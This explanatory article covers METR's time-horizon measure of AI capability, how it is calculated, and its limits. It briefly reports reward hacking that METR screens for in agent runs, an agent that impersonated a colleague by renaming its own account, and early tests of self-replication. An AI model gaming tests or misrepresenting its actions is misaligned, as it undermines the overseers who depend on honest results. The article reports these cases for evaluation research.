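# Measuring AI by the length of human work it can do: time-horizon benchmarks and their limits

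## What does it mean to measure AI by how long the work takes a human?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system has a given chance of completing. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has published figures for new models since. By November 2026, the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached about one human work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information. The figure comes from an update METR published on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*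 as evidence about how much AI could speed up AI research.

Most other measures of AI progress are benchmark scores, the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes successfully. David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper on time horizons, described the usual pattern in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Models score low at first, and developers improve them until scores level off near 100%, or somewhat lower if the benchmark contains errors. Researchers call this saturation. Someone then writes a harder benchmark, but its percentages have no fixed relation to the old ones. To describe progress between 2017 and 2025, people had to compare the tests by eye and argue about how much harder the later ones were.

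METR's method starts from a set of tasks. In one of them, the test taker has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so the test taker must infer them from example files. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rate this task at 56 minutes of human time. For most tasks, such ratings come from human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people called baseliners. AI agents attempt the same tasks. In an agent, a language model works through many steps, such as reading files, running code and looking at the errors, while software called the scaffold gives it tools and runs it in a loop. An automatic check then marks the result.

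Across 170 tasks that take humans from one second to 30 hours, agents nearly always succeed at the shortest and rarely at the longest. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results and finds the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, called the 50% time horizon. For o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, that was about 110 minutes. The 80% time horizon, where the curve passes through 80%, is typically four to six times shorter. The data-conversion script falls between o3's two time horizons, so the curve implies that o3 has between a 50% and 80% chance of completing a task of that length.

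### Why human time

Human time puts very weak and very strong systems on one scale. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little except continue a passage of text. It could pick out, from a few file names, the one likely to hold a password. A work week is about seventy thousand times as long as 2 seconds. No percentage score on a single set of similar questions could cover that range, because the questions GPT-2 could answer are trivial for the models of 2026, and GPT-2 would have scored zero on any that are hard for them. The scale also extends to tests that METR did not write, such as Rein's example of the language benchmarks of the 2010s, whose items typically take people a few seconds each.

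Human working time is also easy to understand without having seen the test. Few people can say what 60% on a science benchmark implies, but anyone who has hired a programmer has some idea how much one can do in two hours. METR's March 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used human time to help explain why models that outperformed experts on most exam-style problems could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. The models almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than one time in ten on tasks that took more than about four hours. METR's explanation was that agents had the knowledge for single steps but struggled to string many steps together.

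METR deliberately left expertise out of this scale. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, pointed out that multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein agreed that this kind of difficulty matters, but said many benchmarks already measure it with problems that fewer and fewer people can solve. METR wanted to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, which Rein admitted was hard to define.

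An August 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that claims about fast or slow progress need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. This includes human time, because hours are equal units of labor but not necessarily of ability. Going from two-second tasks to four-second tasks may take much less improvement than going from two-day tasks to four-day tasks, or much more. When a model's time horizon doubles, it can do tasks that take people twice as long, but how much better it has become is a matter of interpretation.

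### Proposals before 2025

The word "horizon" comes from an attempt to forecast AI, in which nobody was testing a model. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Her estimate multiplies three quantities:

*training computation = F × H × KP^α*

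Here F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of thinking at human speed. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much subjective time the model must spend on a problem before it gets useful feedback on how well it did. The last term is the number of these stretches of experience that a model with P parameters needs, where K and α are constants taken from evidence on how training scales. Training takes comparatively little computation if feedback comes after a second, but much more if each stretch requires a year of simulated thinking.

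Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She found every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and over that range her median estimate rose from about 10^31 to 10^38 arithmetic operations. She thought short horizons would be enough for much useful work, such as answering customer service calls, but that long ones might be necessary for abilities that evolution had shaped over generations lasting many years.

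Cotra defined H, the effective horizon, as a property of a training problem, and there is no obvious way to measure it for a finished model. A model that learned from short episodes might still manage long projects. Estimating H for a given job also took judgment. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra guessed that its effective horizon was much shorter, since much of the learning goes into producing sensible English, and a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

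Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, applied the idea to performance instead of training. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. Ngo thought it was increasingly unhelpful to treat AGI as something a system either is or isn't, so he proposed a spectrum. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time t for each one. A 1-second AGI can answer trivia questions and recognize objects, a 1-hour AGI can sit exams and do most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a 1-month AGI can found a startup or write an operating system. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He expected longer tasks to be harder for AI because even humans find it hard to stay coherent over time, and because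 a model moves further from its training data as a task goes on.

Ngo offered this as a way of thinking and did not specify most of what a measurement would need. He gave no list of "most cognitive tasks" and no rule for weighing one against another. He set aside how much computation the AI may use, and doubted that the exact standard of expertise would matter much. A commenter on his post raised a harder problem by pointing out that a chess grandmaster's one-second glance at a board draws on years of study, so it is unclear how much of that study to count as time spent on the task. The commenter also compared summarizing a 10,000-page book with doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor. Both might take a person a month, but he expected AI to manage the summary soon and the research perhaps never, at least with language models. Ngo conceded that AI would not master all tasks of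 equal length at once, but claimed that it would master them closer together than someone without the framework would expect. He added that a summary as good as an expert's month of work would take AI much longer than a passable one.

METR came to the subject by testing AI for dangerous abilities. It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its early autonomy tests dealt with specific threats, especially whether a model could copy itself to other machines and keep running without human help. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 discusses these tests, and Ngo predicted that AI would pass them by the end of 2025. Unlike the frameworks of Cotra and Ngo, the tests included actual tasks to run on actual models. But a list of dangerous feats provides no common unit of measurement, and a model that fails to replicate itself might be one step short or a hundred.

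The 2025 measure combined the two lines of work, and Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo, Cotra and the researcher Joe Carlsmith with earlier versions of the idea. The measure replaced "most cognitive tasks" with a fixed suite of software and research tasks, and "beats most experts" with reaching a set score on each task. These changes made the concept measurable but also more modest, so an AI with a 110-minute time horizon on METR's suite is far from being a 110-minute AGI in Ngo's sense.

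### What counts as one task

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organization posts its measurements, requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Otherwise, anyone could create a very long task by combining short ones. A thousand separate one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a few facts doesn't count as one long task either, because many people could each search a few pages. The typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

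The rule is easy to apply to an hour's work and gets harder to apply as tasks grow. Cotra (2026) illustrates this with tasks of increasing length in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR. People can't sensibly divide the work of fixing one failing test, because every step depends on the last. A simple browser game, about eight hours' work, has parts, but they overlap, and one person making decisions as they go will probably finish soonest. A month-long project often gains from division. For example, one programmer can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. Work that takes years nearly always requires milestones and teams. A mathematician stuck on one conjecture for a year may be doing a true year-long task, but Cotra suspects that most big software projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each, much as a hundred-question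 arithmetic test is a hundred half-minute tasks.

If large projects can be divided this neatly, agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that isn't in the written plans. Dividing six months of work cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. She also passes on a colleague's suggestion to rate the longest tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would discount work the team can do in parallel.

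### Common misreadings

METR's chart was shared much more widely than its definitions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting screenshots of it on X, often suggesting that AI would soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. When METR issued the November 2026 version, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported MIT Technology Review's comment that people had often misinterpreted the original.

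The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a human. Probably the most natural mistake is to read them as how long an agent can keep working on its own. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would develop by trial and error, and because they have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour. Running all night without making progress would add nothing to an agent's time horizon.

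An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also advises thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can check. Newsroom America reports that in the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own staff do as part of their work, and the staff judged none of the results useful.

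An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance on any particular task may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded at every attempt on about a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help with the mixed group but not with the tasks it always failed. People who want an AI they can leave unsupervised would prefer a 99% time horizon, but METR does not publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

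## Why do scores on short questions say little about long tasks?

In early 2025, AI models could beat experts at exam questions but could not do a remote assistant's job. Part of the reason is that a long task has many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. Long tasks also require skills that a single question hardly tests, such as keeping track of what has happened so far, noticing and fixing mistakes, and deciding what to do next. And once models score near the maximum on an exam, later improvements don't show in their scores.

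### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others, the model has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing the task. A second model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would succeed about 90% of the time. At these accuracies, the two models would differ by about nine answers on a test of a thousand short questions.

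The same reasoning gives the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as

*H = ln s / ln p*

where p is the accuracy per step, s is the success rate and H is the number of steps. For even odds (s = 0.5), a model with 99% accuracy gets through 69 steps and a model with 99.9% gets through 693. Lower down the scale, the same formula gives about 3 steps at 80% accuracy and between 6 and 7 at 90%. So ten percentage points on a short test can be worth three or four extra steps, while less than one point near the top can be worth more than six hundred.

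When a model's accuracy on each step is close to 100%, halving its error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task the model can finish, and going from 99.5% to 99.75% doubles it again, even though the second gain in accuracy is half the size. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can give an illusion of slowing progress for this reason, at a time when METR's time horizons were doubling about every seven months.

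The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. (Half-life models of AI performance also start from a constant chance of failure, but per minute of human time.) Both assumptions are wrong for most real agents, and they skew its predictions in opposite directions. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm. That leaves one lasting error per thousand steps, so the model has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps, ten times as many as an equally accurate model that fixes nothing. A test that marks single answers would give both models the same score. A model that builds on its own mistakes, however, will do worse than the formula predicts.

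### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues looked for this second effect with a task that involved little except repetition. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named one or more of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan that the task required.

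In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. The larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than the smaller ones, although a one-turn test would have shown almost no difference between them.

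Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total properly, even from a wrong starting point, so the fall wasn't just old errors being carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one that contained a chosen number of errors. Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, presumably because the text had become long. Adding wrong answers lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text as it has begun. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, had almost no trouble with length over 100 turns, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

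Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to reason this way were about as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewards success instead of predicting likely text, or because the models no longer see their earlier reasoning and work out each turn from scratch.

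Sinha and colleagues then tested how many words leading reasoning models could handle in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would mean an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ordinary exam with a few hundred questions could not reliably separate these two models, even though GPT-5 could do a sum eighteen times as long.

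The models tested are from 2025, and adding up numbers is not much like a job. The work can be split up, so it isn't a long task by METR's definition, and an agent that can run code could do it with a few lines. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks offer many possible actions and more than one correct plan, and that their measure gives no credit for self-correction. Their experiment is still good evidence that a model can know how to do every step and fail at the whole task.

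### Skills that single questions leave out

Failures in more realistic settings are seldom arithmetic errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It could send messages, but it had lost track of whom it had asked and never checked.

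Wang and colleagues traced the original error in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The first mistake that mattered typically came 18% of the way through a run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Such errors are one reason the steps in a long task are not independent. A false belief near the start can spoil dozens of later steps, which a single check could prevent.

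Claude, a language model, did the labeling, which makes the exact percentages less certain. The sample also includes only failed runs. The study excluded runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and finished the task, because those counted as successes, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover.

Some evidence suggests that they have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in December 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, while the number of reasoning errors hardly changed. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. Repeating failed actions and giving up early can't show up on an exam that allows one answer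 per question.

Long tasks also require making good use of extra time. METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, consists of seven machine learning research engineering problems that agents and human experts can work on for different lengths of time. When both had two hours, the agents of 2024 scored higher than the experts, but with longer budgets the experts scored higher. The problems and scoring were the same, so anyone using the two-hour scores to choose between them for a longer project would have chosen wrongly.

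That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR later added RE-Bench problems to its time-horizon suite, where it counts each as an eight-hour task and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed four of the five problems still in the suite in 86% to 100% of attempts. Opus 4.5 had passed those four in 0% to 50% of attempts and the fifth every time. The problems and solutions are public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. The best agents can therefore match a typical expert's full day of work on most of these problems. These results don't show whether experts would pull ahead again over several days, because a pass mark doesn't measure how scores grow with time.

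Agents do much worse with extra time when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

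The logs show that the agents could build things but didn't know how to use their time. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left, although their papers had not met their own standard. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

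Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But METR's November 2026 update also suggests that judgment is still a weak point. Newsroom America reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to judge.

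### The ceiling on exam scores

Even exams that test something useful eventually saturate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. From 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI's MMLU scores rose by less than four points, the 50% time horizon of its best models rose from about 4 minutes to about 110 minutes.

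This ceiling hides the differences that matter most for long tasks. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on each step can complete ten times as many steps before making a mistake, but an exam where one question in fifteen is faulty can't measure that improvement.

A harder exam only postpones the problem. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 13.4% when it came out in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. Kwa and colleagues point out that the exam excluded questions that the best models of the time could answer. This partly explains the low early scores, which gave little idea of how much work the models could do.

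### What broad benchmark scores can predict

Even so, models that do well on short tests usually do well on long tasks too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks of different kinds agreed nearly as well (0.68) as benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). If one underlying ability explains most of this agreement, a good measure of it should predict time horizons without anyone running a long task.

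The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure that ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the item response theory that testing companies use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

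The resulting number combines many kinds of evidence but has no everyday meaning. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as the price of not tying the index to something like human time. To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. In minutes, it works out as

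*time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)*

OpenAI's o3 has a capability of 2.51 on this scale, which predicts a time horizon of about 108 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 110. GPT-5, at 2.65, has a predicted horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. The fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, had an R² of 0.75 on its own, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model, even though its real software repairs are much more like METR's tasks than a science exam is.

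The result for GPQA Diamond is probably the best evidence that scores on short questions predict performance on long tasks, since the full index includes some agent tasks. But a high correlation is easy to get when the models span several years. Epoch AI notes that METR's measurements run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and that models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, height would predict children's reading ability quite well across ages four to sixteen, but would be of little use within one school class.

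Predicting the time horizons of new models of similar age is a tougher test of the index. In December 2025, according to the news aggregator Aigazine, Epoch AI used it to predict 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5. By March 2026, METR's figures were about 3.7 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5. Every prediction was within a factor of two of METR's figure, but Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI had expected to have the longest time horizon of the three, had the shortest.

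Such predictions can depend heavily on which scores are available, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. Shortly before METR published its result for the model in February 2026, a forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index and fitted the logarithm of time horizon to it, using eight recent models. The first fit put Opus 4.6 far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected on average, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Suspecting that developers publish their most favorable scores, the forecaster settled on about 8.7 hours. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results, which suggested that the index had overestimated the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2. After a new fit, Opus 4.6 dropped slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

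METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered this to 11 hours and 59 minutes after correcting a mistake in its statistical model. The forecast of 8.7 hours was therefore too low, but not by much given the uncertainty of the measurement, since Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, the estimate was only 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed the RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 had done so well. The estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was about 5.8 hours, although the revised index had placed it slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

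A closer fit doesn't necessarily show that the index can predict performance on long tasks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, and found that it matched METR's 50% time horizons with an R² above 0.99. It predicted time horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not properly check either prediction at the time because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

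On this record, we can estimate a new model's time horizon from a broad set of benchmark scores, often to within a factor of two. The estimate is useful when a proper measurement takes weeks, but it is not precise enough to rank models released a few months apart. The scores also can't be converted into hours until someone has tested enough models on long tasks, and even then the conversion may need to be redone. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it calculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which slightly changed the values for earlier models too, so *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* had to start with a new fit.

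## How is a time horizon calculated?

To calculate a time horizon, METR runs an agent on a suite of tasks and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. METR has described the steps for Time Horizon 1.1, the 228-task suite it introduced in January 2026. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, but Newsroom America reports that METR still rated difficulty by how long human testers took.

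### Running the tasks

METR first gets the model working properly as an agent. It tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a scaffold, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. These tasks don't count toward the result. If METR adjusted the scaffold on the tasks that do count, it might tailor the software to them, and the score would then overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

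METR (2026) says it uses one of two scaffolds for most of its measurements. In ReAct, the model takes an action, such as running a command, sees the result and chooses the next action. Triframe adds some deliberation before each action. In the version Kwa and colleagues describe, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average rating.

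After choosing the scaffold, METR runs the agent six times on each task in the larger test set, because the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Each run starts afresh and ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The roughly one thousand runs should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and more checks follow.

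METR mainly checks runs for reward hacking, where an agent passes the automatic test without doing the intended work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. If an agent clearly cheated, METR changes a success to a failure. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens.

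### Fitting the curve

The curve needs a success or failure for every run, but some tasks give partial scores. For these tasks, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. On most of them, the threshold is the target score the human baseliners were trying to reach.

METR also gives less weight to the many tasks that belong to families of similar tasks, because an agent that can do one, such as building a 3×3 crossword, can probably do the next, such as building a 5×5 one. Each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of nine therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks, which keeps it from dominating the result.

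The curve itself is a logistic curve:

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the formula to the agent's results gives the values of *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 50%. The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of task length, such as from one hour to two or from four hours to eight, counts as one unit.

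GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. METR put its 50% time horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the two figures together determine the slope:

*β = ln 4 / log₂(137/25) = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565*

A 30-minute task is 2.19 doublings shorter than 137 minutes. Multiplying by 0.565 gives 1.24, which the formula converts to a 78% chance of success. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than 137 minutes, which gives −1.02 and a 26% chance. METR elsewhere lists GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 26 minutes, but using that figure doesn't change either percentage after rounding.

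With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. Under the formula, GPT-5's chance of success therefore falls gradually, from about 66% on a one-hour task to 39% on a four-hour one.

The 80% time horizon adds less independent information than it seems to. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so if GPT-5's 80% time horizon is about five and a half times shorter than its 50% time horizon, its 20% time horizon must be about five and a half times longer, at about 12.5 hours. METR (2026) notes that a model's 80% time horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. The extra successes flatten the best-fitting curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even if the model does them as well as before. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR did not think it had enough tasks to fit one, and it wanted a method that people could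 easily understand.

The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' scores. METR therefore has to estimate only two numbers for each agent, and one model's results can't change another's time horizon. But the method depends on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

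### How precise is the result?

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results many times to see how much the time horizon changes. For each resample, a program draws task families at random from the suite with replacement, so some families can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. Finally, it fits a new curve to the resampled data and records the time horizon. The middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval.

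Resampling whole families matters because similar tasks don't provide independent evidence. An agent that is good at crosswords may pass every task in the crossword family, and counting each pass as separate evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. The procedure takes a lot of computation; METR estimates that reproducing its full analysis requires about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

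The intervals are wide. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For earlier models, the interval typically ran from about half the estimate to about twice it. The interval for Opus 4.5 extended further upward because the suite was starting to run out of tasks the model failed. If a resampled suite contains few such tasks, the curve doesn't fall to 50% until task lengths far beyond those the model attempted.

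Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures. For example, if the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's time horizon will be too high, so much of the error cancels out. But it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

A model's estimated time horizon can change substantially when the tasks change. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a new task suite, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. The new figure was still within the old interval of 68 to 281 minutes. The worked example above would also give a different result on the new suite.

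The published intervals also leave out some sources of error. METR calculates them as if each task's human time were exactly known, even when only one or two people completed the task or METR estimated the time. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider. The intervals also don't cover decisions that METR makes once for the whole evaluation, such as which scaffold to use and how to treat cheating.

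### The first results

Kwa and colleagues tested the method on 170 tasks from three sources. Of the longer tasks, 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, and seven were the RE-Bench research problems. The researchers wrote the remaining 66 because HCAST tasks take at least a minute, which is too long for the earliest language models. These tasks, called software atomic actions, are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which team should look into an alert. To reduce bias, the researchers wrote them before seeing how any AI did on them.

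The study used more than 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. It covered 12 AI models that were among the best of their time and four that were slightly behind, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025. The researchers aimed for eight runs per task instead of the current six.

OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the researchers tested the closest available substitutes. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work with the scaffold, so they scored it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task without running it. This was a reasonable guess, since the much stronger GPT-3 substitute had scored zero on all of those tasks.

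The logarithm of a task's human time was a good predictor of its average success rate across all 16 models, with an R² of about 0.83. But averaging over models of very different ability smooths out much of the irregularity, so human time predicts much less well whether a particular model will pass a particular task. The curves also fitted imperfectly at about one minute, where the short tasks gave way to HCAST and success rates dropped abruptly, perhaps because the tasks changed in kind as well as in length.

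The best-known result at the time of the March 2025 announcement was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. METR lists its 50% time horizon as 56 minutes on the original suite, with an interval of 28 to 94 minutes, and 60 minutes on the later suite. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% time horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

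The study's results for particular models are now out of date, as the longest time horizon has grown from about an hour to about a work week. The researchers were always more confident about the rate of growth than about any one model's time horizon. If every measured time horizon were twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would be the same.

### How much does the scaffold matter?

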